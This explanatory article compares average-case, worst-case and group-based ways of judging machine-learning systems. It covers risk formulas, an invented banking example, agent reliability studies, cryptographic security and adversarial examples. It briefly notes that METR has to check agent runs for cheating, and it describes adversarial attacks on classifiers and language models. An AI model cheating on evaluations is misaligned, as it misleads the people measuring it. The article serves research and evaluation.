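# Average-case, worst-case and distributional reasoning in machine learning, AI safety and fairness research

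## What "average case", "worst case" and "distribution" mean

Average-case, worst-case and distributional reasoning are ways of judging a machine-learning system by its successes and failures. A machine-learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer, and almost every such system makes some mistakes. Average-case reasoning is about how often the system goes wrong in ordinary use. Worst-case reasoning is about how badly it could go wrong, including when someone attacks it. Distributional reasoning is about whether the errors are spread roughly evenly across everyone or fall mostly on the same few people.

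Machine-learning engineers mostly report averages, AI safety researchers worry about attackers and catastrophes, and fairness researchers look at the people whom a system serves least well. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their titles and abstracts, so the boundaries between categories are imprecise. Silva defines AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe ("aligning" a system means getting it to pursue what people intend). AI ethics, which largely overlaps with fairness research, studies the harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination and unjustly shared burdens. Work on the robustness of narrow or already deployed models went into a separate reliability class, so much of the research on worst-case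 inputs does not count as AI safety. Papers without a safety, ethics or reliability focus went under general machine learning. Safety's share of the papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% over the six years. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as one of justice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that 95.4% of 3,555 papers from the two fields do not engage with the other field.

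### Loss and its average

All the measures are based on loss, a number that measures how bad a system's output is on one case. For a classifier (a system that sorts inputs into categories), the usual loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Researchers write the loss as ℓ(θ; x, y), where θ stands for the system, x for the input and y for the right answer. A loss of 1 for every error counts a wrong caption on a holiday photo as equally bad as a wrong name on an arrest warrant. Anyone who thinks the second is worse needs a different loss, perhaps one measured in money or injuries.

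The average needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution D, which says how often each kind of case turns up. The expected loss, which researchers also call the risk, is then

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\ell(\theta; x, y)\,]$$

The average-case loss is found by multiplying each possible case's loss by its probability and adding up the results. Nobody knows D exactly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard solution, which is to average the loss over a held-out test set of cases the system did not see in training. If the test cases are a random sample from D, this estimate is not systematically too high or too low. It may still be slightly off, and more cases bring it closer to the true average.

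They also point out that a system with low expected loss can do arbitrarily badly on any given case, since a case that comes up once in a million adds only a millionth of its loss to the average.

### The worst input

A researcher in adversarial robustness, the study of how systems hold up against inputs that someone has altered on purpose, replaces the average with a maximum:

$$R_{\text{input}}(\theta) = \max_{(x,y)\in A}\,\ell(\theta; x, y)$$

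The set A contains the allowed inputs. In security work, it comes from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Uesato and colleagues let A be every input with nonzero probability under D. In both cases, the formula takes the maximum over A, so a single input determines its value, no matter how rarely that input occurs.

The worst case is very hard to measure. A thousand random cases give a decent estimate of an average, but the maximum may occur in a case that nobody sampled. Finding it by brute force means searching the whole input space, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions (for an image, the number of pixel values). Whoever runs the search would also need to know the right answer for every new input, which is what the system is meant to learn.

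There is a further snag with the 0-or-1 loss, which is that the maximum equals 1 for any system that errs anywhere in the set. It can't rank two imperfect classifiers. So robustness researchers mostly use a hybrid, which Uesato and colleagues call adversarial risk:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big]$$

A single measure can combine the average and the worst case. For each ordinary case x, it takes the worst loss that any change within a small distance ε can produce, where ε is small enough that the right answer stays the same. It then averages these worst losses over ordinary cases.

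When a paper reports a system's accuracy "under attack", the figure normally reflects adversarial risk as measured with one particular attack. That attack can miss harmful changes that exist, so the measured risk is only a lower bound on the true adversarial risk. A test-set average can err in either direction, but measuring with a weak attack tends to make the system look more robust than it is.

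### The worst-off group

In fairness research the maximum runs over groups of people:

$$R_{\text{group}}(\theta) = \max_{g\in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\,\ell(\theta; x, y)\,]$$

G is a list of groups, and P_g is the distribution of cases within group g. The measure is the largest of the average losses computed separately for each group. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) use the accuracy counterpart, worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy a model reaches on any listed group. They equate maximizing this accuracy with the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off fare.

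This maximum is taken over group averages, so it hides differences within each group. A 5% error rate for a group could mean that the system misreads every member 5% of the time, or that it always misreads the same 5% of members and never the rest. Only a finer list of groups would distinguish these cases, and the maximum leaves out any group that isn't on the list.

The reason a plain average misses a badly served group is visible in the arithmetic. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write the population as a mixture, in which group k makes up a share α of the cases. The overall risk is then the sum of the group risks, each multiplied by its share:

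$$R(\theta) = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k(\theta)$$

If a group's share is small, a high risk for that group hardly changes the total. They use the term "representation disparity" for this combination of low average loss and high loss for the worst group. Their opening example is a speech recognizer with high overall accuracy and systematically high errors on minority accents.

The word "distribution" has a second meaning here. Hashimoto and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as a resource to be allocated, much as economists speak of the distribution of income. A statistician who asks about the distribution wants to know each group's share α, while a philosopher wants to know how the risks compare across groups. Two people can use the word for these different parts of the same sum without noticing.

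*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula from the problem of changing conditions rather than from a concern for fairness. Suppose the system could face any mix of the groups after release. The loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest group loss. The worst mix therefore consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, and keeping the highest group loss low keeps the loss low on every possible mix. The groups need not be people; one group in the paper consists of photographs of waterbirds against a land background.

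### The worst outcome

Researchers on catastrophic risk usually use "worst case" to mean the worst event in the world that could follow from a system's use, including through what people do with its output and what the system does next. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a research note from the Alignment Research Center, defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. Its running example is an engineering assistant that might, given some project description, suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm.

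The California Legislature's SB 53 (2025), which concerns developers of the most advanced models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up through many separate small decisions, however large the total.

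This maximum doesn't involve an average either, because it depends only on one event at its full severity. But measuring or reducing the danger usually brings probability back in. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability, over a stated distribution of inputs, that a detector would flag the system's action as catastrophic. This is again an expected loss, with a loss of 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, including ordinary errors. It differs from everyday engineering in what the loss counts, and in that a test set is of little use when billions of samples might not contain one catastrophe.

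The essay *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses the phrase even more narrowly, only for work on preventing outcomes with vast amounts of suffering. Such outcomes could occur even if people kept advanced AI under control.

The meanings of "worst case" are easy to confuse because the term covers a fooled image classifier, a badly served minority and a disaster. But each can occur without the others. The worst input may have trivial consequences, such as a doctored photo landing in the wrong album. A catastrophe may happen without an attacker. And a group can fare badly on ordinary inputs, day after day, without any single event that anyone would report.

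Some order does hold among the first measures. For one system and one loss, the average can never exceed the worst-off group's loss, and neither can exceed the loss on the worst input, as long as the allowed set takes in every group's cases. Adversarial risk also lies between the average and the worst input, but whether it is above or below the worst-off group's loss depends on the system. (Statisticians have measures in between as well, such as the average over the worst 5% of cases.)

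### An invented example with four models

In this invented example, a bank wants software that reads customers' written payment instructions and carries them out. Most customers (90%) write in the country's main language (group M), and the other 10% write in a minority language (group m). In an attack, a fraudster rewords a message without changing its meaning, and the attack figure is the share of messages for which some rewording produces an error. Models A, B and C make payments on their own, while model D only drafts them and a clerk has to approve each one.

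| Model | Errors on M | Errors on m | Average | Worst-off group | Under attack | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% | **3.0%** | 12% | 60% | no cap |
| B | 4% | 5% | 4.1% | **5%** | 70% | no cap |
| C | 6% | 9% | 6.3% | 9% | **25%** | no cap |
| D | 7% | 7% | 7.0% | 7% | 40% | **capped** |

By the mixture formula, Model A's average error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.0%. It makes 3,000 errors in 100,000 messages, fewer than any other model, which is a serious point in its favour. But 1,200 of those errors fall on group m, which has 10% of the customers and gets 40% of the errors. Model B makes 4,100 errors, 500 of them on group m. Switching from A to B would therefore mean 700 fewer errors for the minority and 1,800 more for the majority. Whether that is a good trade can't be determined by arithmetic.

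Model B, the best choice for group m, is also the easiest to fool. Model C holds up far better against the fraudster, and the bank pays for this every ordinary day with an error rate about twice A's. Model D looks like the weakest of the lot if one reads only the average, and it wins on the one criterion that the error rates don't express. A wrong draft costs the clerk some time, while a wrong payment from an unsupervised model could be as large as the account behind it. To see D's advantage at all, the bank has to measure loss in money. (The cap is only as good as the clerk, of course. One who approves everything without reading it removes it.)

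Part of the choice depends on facts that the bank could check. A's lead in average error depends on the 90–10 split. If group m makes up a share p of the customers, A's average error is 2 + 10p percent and B's is 4 + p percent, which are equal when p is about 22%. In a branch where 30% of customers write in the minority language, B has the lower average error too, 4.3% against 5.0%, even if nobody's view of fairness has changed. Similarly, C would have the lowest average error if fraudsters sent more than about 9% of all messages and always found the rewording that works.

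The bank would also have to estimate these figures from a test. In a random sample of 1,000 messages, only about 100 would come from group m. Model A's 12% on that group, the figure that matters most to the minority, would then have a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, compared with about half a point for its overall rate. The gap between A and B on group m would be barely distinguishable from chance.

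Even if the bank tests for as long as it takes, and everyone accepts the whole table as well as the customer shares and the frequency of fraud, they can still disagree about which system is best. An engineer can choose A because it makes the fewest mistakes, while an advocate for the minority-language customers can choose B. The head of security can choose C, and a director worried about the one payment that would bankrupt the bank can choose D.

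## The case for judging systems by their average performance

The engineer who chose model A cares about the total number of mistakes. If the bank handles ten million messages a year, a difference of one percentage point in the average error rate means 100,000 more payments that somebody has to trace and correct. The total loss is the average loss times the number of cases, so anyone who wants to cut the total has to cut the average.

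Most training procedures also optimize an average. In the standard method, empirical risk minimization, researchers collect n examples with known right answers and choose, from a family Θ of candidate systems, the one with the lowest average loss on those examples.

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The "empirical risk" is the average loss over the available examples, and it serves as an estimate of the true risk R(θ). Training a neural network means making a long series of small adjustments to its parameters, and most of these adjustments lower the loss on a handful of examples.

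A system's average performance on its training examples makes it look better than it is. The system could memorize every example and still be useless on new ones, so engineers report its average on a held-out test set instead.

### Why a sample can measure an average

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of held-out cases that a test needs. Suppose the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, and the n test cases are independent random draws from the distribution D. Then the measured average R̂ is unlikely to be far from the true average R:

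$$P\big(|\hat R - R| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, t is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,445 cases. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or the size of the system, so 18,445 cases are enough for both a spam filter and the largest image classifier. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. In practice the number needed is often much smaller, because the inequality allows for the least favourable error rate. If the true rate is near 3%, roughly 1,100 cases are enough.

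This holds for a system that the engineers fixed before they looked at the test cases. If they try many systems on the same cases and keep the winner, its score will be partly luck. But the remedy is surprisingly cheap. With 1,000 candidates, about 53,000 cases are enough to put all 1,000 measured error rates within a point of the truth at once, and the candidate with the best score is then at most two points worse than the best one available. The same argument, with training examples in place of test cases, is the simplest justification for empirical risk minimization. (A modern neural network has far too many possible settings for this version of the argument to give a useful number, which is one more reason to keep a separate test set.)

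Random testing gives no comparable guarantee about the worst case. If a system fails on one input in a million, there is about a 98% chance that 18,445 random cases will include no failures. Nearly every tester would then see the same results as from a flawless system, and no statistical method can tell two systems apart from identical results. If n random cases include no failures, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in n, but not how bad a failure could be. Limiting the possible harm requires knowing something about how the system works inside or restricting what its output can do, as the bank does by having a clerk approve every draft.

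Engineers argue that a team makes progress more easily when it can measure it, because a team that aims at a number nobody can estimate may not know whether last month's work helped. An easily measured quantity still isn't necessarily the important one.

### No guarantee covers every possible problem

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method is sure to do well on every problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives the version for supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers). In this version, every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible two-category problems.

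Suppose a learner has seen some inputs with their labels, 0 or 1, and must guess the label of a new input. Exactly half of the possible labellings that agree with what it has seen give the new input a 1, so any guess is right in half of them. The same is true of every other unseen input. For any learner that doesn't guess at random, there is also a worst-case labelling on which all its guesses are wrong.

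Every successful learner therefore works only because the problems people give it aren't a random sample of all conceivable ones. Most of the labellings the theorem covers are patternless noise that nobody would want to learn. The 2023 paper argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks happen to suit it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, defend a single general bias towards simple problems, meaning those whose labels have a short description.

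The argument also applies to engineers. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that scientists who choose between learning methods by testing them on held-out data are assuming something about which problems occur. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every problem, but only if the test cases are drawn at random from the distribution that the system will later face, which is also an assumption about the world. The theorems do not rule out narrower guarantees, such as a proof that no tiny change to a particular photograph will alter its label. Most robustness researchers are asking for guarantees of this kind.

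### The slow inputs that nobody sends

Engineers' favourite example comes from the theory of algorithms, where worst-case analysis has long been the usual standard. Linear programming means maximizing a weighted sum, such as a factory's profit, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as the labour and steel it uses. The limits define a region with flat faces, and if a best solution exists, at least one is at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better.

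In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of problems on which this walk takes absurdly long:

$$\text{maximize } x_d \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_1\le 1,\quad \varepsilon x_{j-1}\le x_j\le 1-\varepsilon x_{j-1}\ \ (j=2,\dots,d)$$

ε can be any number between 0 and ½. With two variables and ε = ¼, the region has corners at (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1), and the aim is to reach the highest one. A single step up the left-hand edge gets from (0, 0) to (0, 1). But a simplex method that uses Bland's rule, which always moves the lowest-numbered variable that helps, goes through (1, ¼) and (1, ¾) first and so visits all four corners. Each further variable doubles the number of corners, and with d variables the method takes 2^d − 1 steps to visit them all. With 50 variables, a computer doing a million steps a second would need about 36 years.

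Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that the number of steps the simplex method takes in practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and decades of use support this. Anyone choosing an algorithm by its worst case would have rejected the simplex method, even though it is one of the most useful algorithms.

Average-case analysis looked like the natural way to explain the gap, and in the 1970s and 1980s several researchers proved that the simplex method is fast on average over random linear programs. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, found this unconvincing, because the linear programs that people need to solve may look nothing like random ones. (The same complaint applies to a machine-learning test set full of cases that its users will never send.) Their alternative mixes the two kinds of analysis:

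$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\,C(x+\sigma\lVert x\rVert\, g)\,\big]$$

Here C is the running time, g is random noise and σ is the strength of the noise. An opponent picks the worst input x he can find, and then the noise slightly changes every number in it. When σ is zero, this is the worst case, and when σ is very large, it is an average over random inputs. Adversarial risk, which robustness researchers use, also combines worst-case and average-case reasoning, but in the opposite order, since the opponent slightly changes a case drawn at random.

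Spielman and Teng proved that, with this noise, the expected running time grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/σ, instead of doubling with every variable. Their first bound grew like n⁸⁶d⁵⁵σ⁻³⁰ for d variables and n constraints, which was hardly practical. Bach and Huiberts have since reduced the main term to σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) steps and shown that the dependence on σ can hardly be improved. The usual interpretation is that slow inputs like Klee and Minty's are rare exceptions, and that a little noise is enough to make them fast to solve.

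But that reading has problems. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that usually fewer than 0.1% of the entries in real linear programs are non-zero, while the noise in Spielman and Teng's theorem changes every entry, including the zeros. If the noise changes only the non-zero entries, the simplex method with Bland's rule still takes exponential time on Klee and Minty's problem. The theorem also gives better guarantees with more noise, whereas software manuals tell users to enter their data as precisely as they can. And small changes to real data can have large effects. In one well-known test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the coefficients of a single constraint made the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. Bach and colleagues instead base their explanation on how programmers write simplex software, including its small numerical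 tolerances and the way it rescales its inputs.

So smoothed analysis has not fully settled why the simplex method is fast. But users knew it was fast long before anyone had a good theory, because they had run it on the problems they had. Their experience doesn't show that bad inputs never matter. Most people who solve linear programs just want the answer and have no reason to submit Klee and Minty's problem, whereas a fraudster writing to a bank's software has a reason to look for inputs it handles badly.

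### Unrealistic attackers

Engineers also have an argument about attackers, and some of its best-known proponents worked on machine-learning security. By 2018 there was a large literature on adversarial examples, inputs an attacker has designed to make a system err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker gets a randomly chosen input, typically an image, and may change it only very slightly, supposedly so that a person wouldn't notice.

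"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would be limited to making imperceptible changes to a given input. The usual example was a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car would misread. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway because the wind blows them over. Spammers also write whatever gets through the filter, rather than starting from a random e-mail and changing it imperceptibly.

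Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the system will get the next ordinary input wrong. Many of the proposed defences raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, which made even this very crude attack more likely to succeed. They advised assuming that a higher test error makes a system less secure, which makes average performance central to security as well.

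Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a section of the same paper. He argued that attackers care less about how many errors a model makes than about whether those errors are easy to find and work every time. He proposed weighting accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are likely to be present. In his example, one hardened model was worth its additional errors on ordinary inputs only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Model C's break-even point at the bank, about 9% fraudulent messages, comes from the same kind of calculation.

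Goodfellow's sum is still an average, over a distribution that includes attackers, so an engineer who judges systems by their average performance can accept it. Its weak point is the frequency assigned to each failure, which can rise once attackers find it. Fraudsters repeat a trick that works, whereas stop signs don't fall over more often because a car misreads them. Gilmer and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a good enough average makes a system safe, because on one artificial dataset an attacker could reliably find errors even when the test error was below one in a hundred million. The paper is now dated, and its criticism applies to defences against tiny changes, so attackers who can send anything they like remain as dangerous as before.

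### What one success rate hides

The main objection to averages is that, even without an attacker, two systems with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much people can rely on them. This difference has become more important as companies deploy agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps.

The best-known measure of progress in agents depends on this choice. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gives each agent a set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long a human expert would take to do each one. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons are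 measured in human time, and the agent usually takes much less time than that.

On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest at the time, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of more than ten. The 80% horizon was also about the same as for older models, so it showed hardly any progress even though the 50% horizon was a record. Over a longer period, METR finds very similar trends for both. The 50% estimate was uncertain, with a range that extended beyond 20 hours. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values mostly fell within the earlier ranges. Newer models have since become too capable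 for that set too, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

A 50% success rate can mean several things. METR describes GPT-5 as having a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users can learn to avoid the tasks that always fail, but the tasks with mixed results are harder to plan around.

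Researchers can distinguish consistent failures on particular tasks from random failures by running every task many times. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, it succeeds on k independent attempts in a row with probability p^k. For example, two agents could each average 70%. If the first always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the others, it will pass 20 straight attempts on 70% of them. If the second has a 70% chance on every task, it will pass 20 straight attempts on fewer than one task in a thousand.

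In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 office tasks of this sort, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, running each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if it left the right records in the database and made no unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), succeeded in 57.4% of single attempts and got 17.6% of the tasks right all 20 times. The models were therefore 9 points apart on average but 30 points apart in the share of tasks they got right every time. About 70% of Claude Opus 5's successes came on tasks it got right every time, compared with about 30% for Kimi-K3. Many failed attempts also ended cleanly, after tool calls that had worked, so a customer might not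 have noticed anything wrong until later.

Coding agents show a similar drop. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), the number of tasks an agent solved in all three trials was typically a third to a half of the number it solved at least once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose a good deal. Their reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to rewording and faults, and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. It covers only two benchmarks, and the formula involves some judgement, since an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. Even so, a rise in average accuracy clearly doesn't guarantee a similar rise in reliability.

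### Stating the reliability required

The engineer can accept nearly all of this and still defend averages. The share of tasks on which a system succeeds in all 20 attempts is itself an average over tasks, with a loss of 0 if every attempt succeeds and 1 otherwise. METR's two horizons come from the same curve. The mistake was reporting a figure for one level of reliability to people who needed another, and the fix is to state the level the job requires and test at that level.

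Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent should meet stricter requirements the more it does without a person checking. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reads its code but unacceptable for issuing refunds unsupervised. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins, so that nobody can pick a threshold the agent has already passed. It also keeps the measures separate, so that a high score on one can't make up for a bad score on another.

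*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers on agents give only the average success rate, too often from a single run, and rarely state the number of runs. Repeating the same tasks improves precision only up to a point. Li and colleagues had 10,140 attempts for each model, which would give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points if all the attempts were independent. For Claude Opus 5, it was actually 1.9 points, because 20 attempts at one refund reveal little about other refunds. A team that wants a more precise average needs more tasks. METR also has to check its runs for cheating.

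High reliability takes many trials to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 independent trials without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 trials, the tester needs about 300,000. METR reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 kept its shape up to 99%, the horizon there would be about seven seconds, but this figure mostly shows that a curve fitted to longer tasks is a poor guide to near-perfect reliability.

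The engineer's method becomes impractical when the target failure rate is very low. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft engineers therefore also analyse how each part could fail and what would happen next, and design the aircraft so that a single failure doesn't bring it down.

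## The case for assuming the worst input

Cryptographers, who design ciphers and other ways of keeping data secret, have to plan for attackers who deliberately look for weaknesses, whereas aircraft engineers can assume that a bolt's failure isn't deliberate. If a million random attempts to break a cipher fail, cryptographers still learn almost nothing about what a clever attacker would do, so they needed a theory that doesn't depend on such tests.

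Part of the case for assuming the worst input dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist teaching in Paris, published his requirements for military ciphers. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret value that sender and receiver share. The enemy can learn how a cipher works from lost equipment or a clerk who changes sides, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system. A cipher that is secure against an enemy with this much knowledge is also secure against one who knows less.

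Modern definitions make an equally pessimistic assumption about the attacker's methods. Under a definition that grew out of Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's work in the early 1980s, the attacker picks two messages of equal length. Someone else draws a key at random, tosses a coin b to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and hands over the result. The attacker then guesses which message it was. The cipher is secure if, for every efficient attacker A,

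$$\Pr[A \text{ guesses } b] \le \tfrac12 + \text{negl}(n)$$

Here n is the length of the key in bits. An efficient attacker is any procedure, known or not yet invented, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A negligible quantity eventually falls below 1/n^c for every number c, as 2^(−n) does. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the inequality means that seeing the encrypted message gives the attacker practically no help.

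The definition allows a tiny advantage because an attacker might always guess the right key. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

### Cryptography also needs problems that are hard on average

Cryptography, which AI safety researchers often treat as the model of worst-case reasoning, is worst-case only about the attacker. Its definition of security averages the attacker's chance of success over randomly drawn keys, so a few bad keys do little harm. The Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher from 1977, had four keys with which encrypting a message twice gave back the original. But it had 72 quadrillion keys in all, so hardly anyone would ever draw one of the four.

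Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that a cipher is secure. They usually prove that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that no one has yet been able to solve. Random keys produce random instances of that problem, so nearly all of those instances have to be hard. Cryptographers therefore can't use a problem with only a few hard instances, such as the ones Klee and Minty constructed for the simplex method.

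In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on subset sum, the problem of finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every instance of this problem. But Merkle and Hellman's keys produced instances of a special kind, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found an efficient way to solve those.

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that for some problems, hardness in the worst case guarantees hardness on average. His problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in n dimensions. A lattice consists of every point reachable from the origin by adding whole-number multiples of n independent vectors. Finding the shortest nonzero combination of these vectors is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions nobody knows an efficient method that always gets even moderately close.

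Ajtai's random problem looks quite different. It starts with m random lists a₁, …, a_m, each containing n numbers between 0 and q − 1. The task is to find small whole numbers z₁, …, z_m, not all zero, for which

$$z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m \equiv 0 \pmod q$$

In other words, every entry of the sum must be a multiple of q. Ajtai proved that a program that solves a reasonable fraction of these random instances would also find fairly short vectors in every lattice.

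1. Take any lattice at all, and use n long independent vectors from it as the edges of a large slanted box. Cut each edge into q equal parts, which divides the box into qⁿ small cells.
2. Pick m lattice points in the box at random, and write down the position of each point's cell as a list of n numbers between 0 and q − 1. If the box is large enough and not too flat, these lists are almost perfectly random, whichever lattice they came from.
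3. Give the lists to the program, which returns the small multipliers z₁, …, z_m.
4. Multiply each point's displacement from the corner of its cell by its multiplier, and add up the results. The multiplied points add up to a lattice point. So do the multiplied corners, because the equation makes them add up to a whole number of box edges. The sum of the displacements is the difference between the two, so it is a lattice vector as well. It is short because the cells and the multipliers are small.
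5. Repeat with the shorter vectors until they stop getting shorter.

The program can't do worse on a difficult lattice, because the lists in step 2 contain almost no information about it. So if finding short vectors is hard for even some lattices, Ajtai's random instances must be hard too, and a designer who draws keys this way avoids Merkle and Hellman's mistake. But nobody has proved that the lattice problem is hard, and the reduction finds only fairly short vectors, which is easier than finding the shortest. In 2024 the American standards institute NIST published a lattice-based standard for exchanging keys that should resist quantum computers. Its designers chose the key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need, because the theorem is too loose to set them.

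### Adversarial examples

Ajtai's reduction turns a program that works on random instances into one that works on all of them. Nobody has a comparable reduction for image classifiers. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for people to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel a photograph. Other networks, including some trained on different pictures, often mislabeled the altered images too, so the failures were not specific to one network.

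Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation the following year in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from n pixel values, each with about the same weight, and every value changes by a tiny amount. If the changes go up and down at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the total effect grows like √n. If they all happen to push the score the same way, it grows like n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the worst change of this size has nearly 390 times the effect of a typical random one. Tests with random noise would make such a classifier look very stable. (Real networks do more than add up evidence, and researchers still disagree about how much this explains.)

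Aleksander Mądry and colleagues turned the worst case into a training objective in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

$$\min_\theta\ R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

Researchers call this min-max training because it minimizes adversarial risk, which already contains a maximum over small changes to the input. For each training image, the method searches for a small change that raises the loss, then adjusts the network to do better on the altered image. No one can find the true maximum for a large network, so the method's success depends on how good the search is. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, a network trained this way classified about 87% of ordinary images correctly and about 46% under a strong attack.

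Progress since then has been slow. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on the same test, the best result at the time, while ordinary classifiers got nearly all unaltered images right. They estimated that people would score only about 90% on the altered images, because some of the changes obscure what the picture shows. They also predicted that larger networks and more data would bring classifiers closer to 90%, but that the scale needed would be impractical. These figures are for tiny changes, the narrow kind of attack that Gilmer and colleagues thought unrealistic.

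Language models have a similar problem. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini points out that a model can look aligned on ordinary requests, but people want one that stays aligned in the worst case. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that even game-playing systems far better than any human, such as AlphaZero, have proved highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and concludes that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average-case ability.

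### The security mindset

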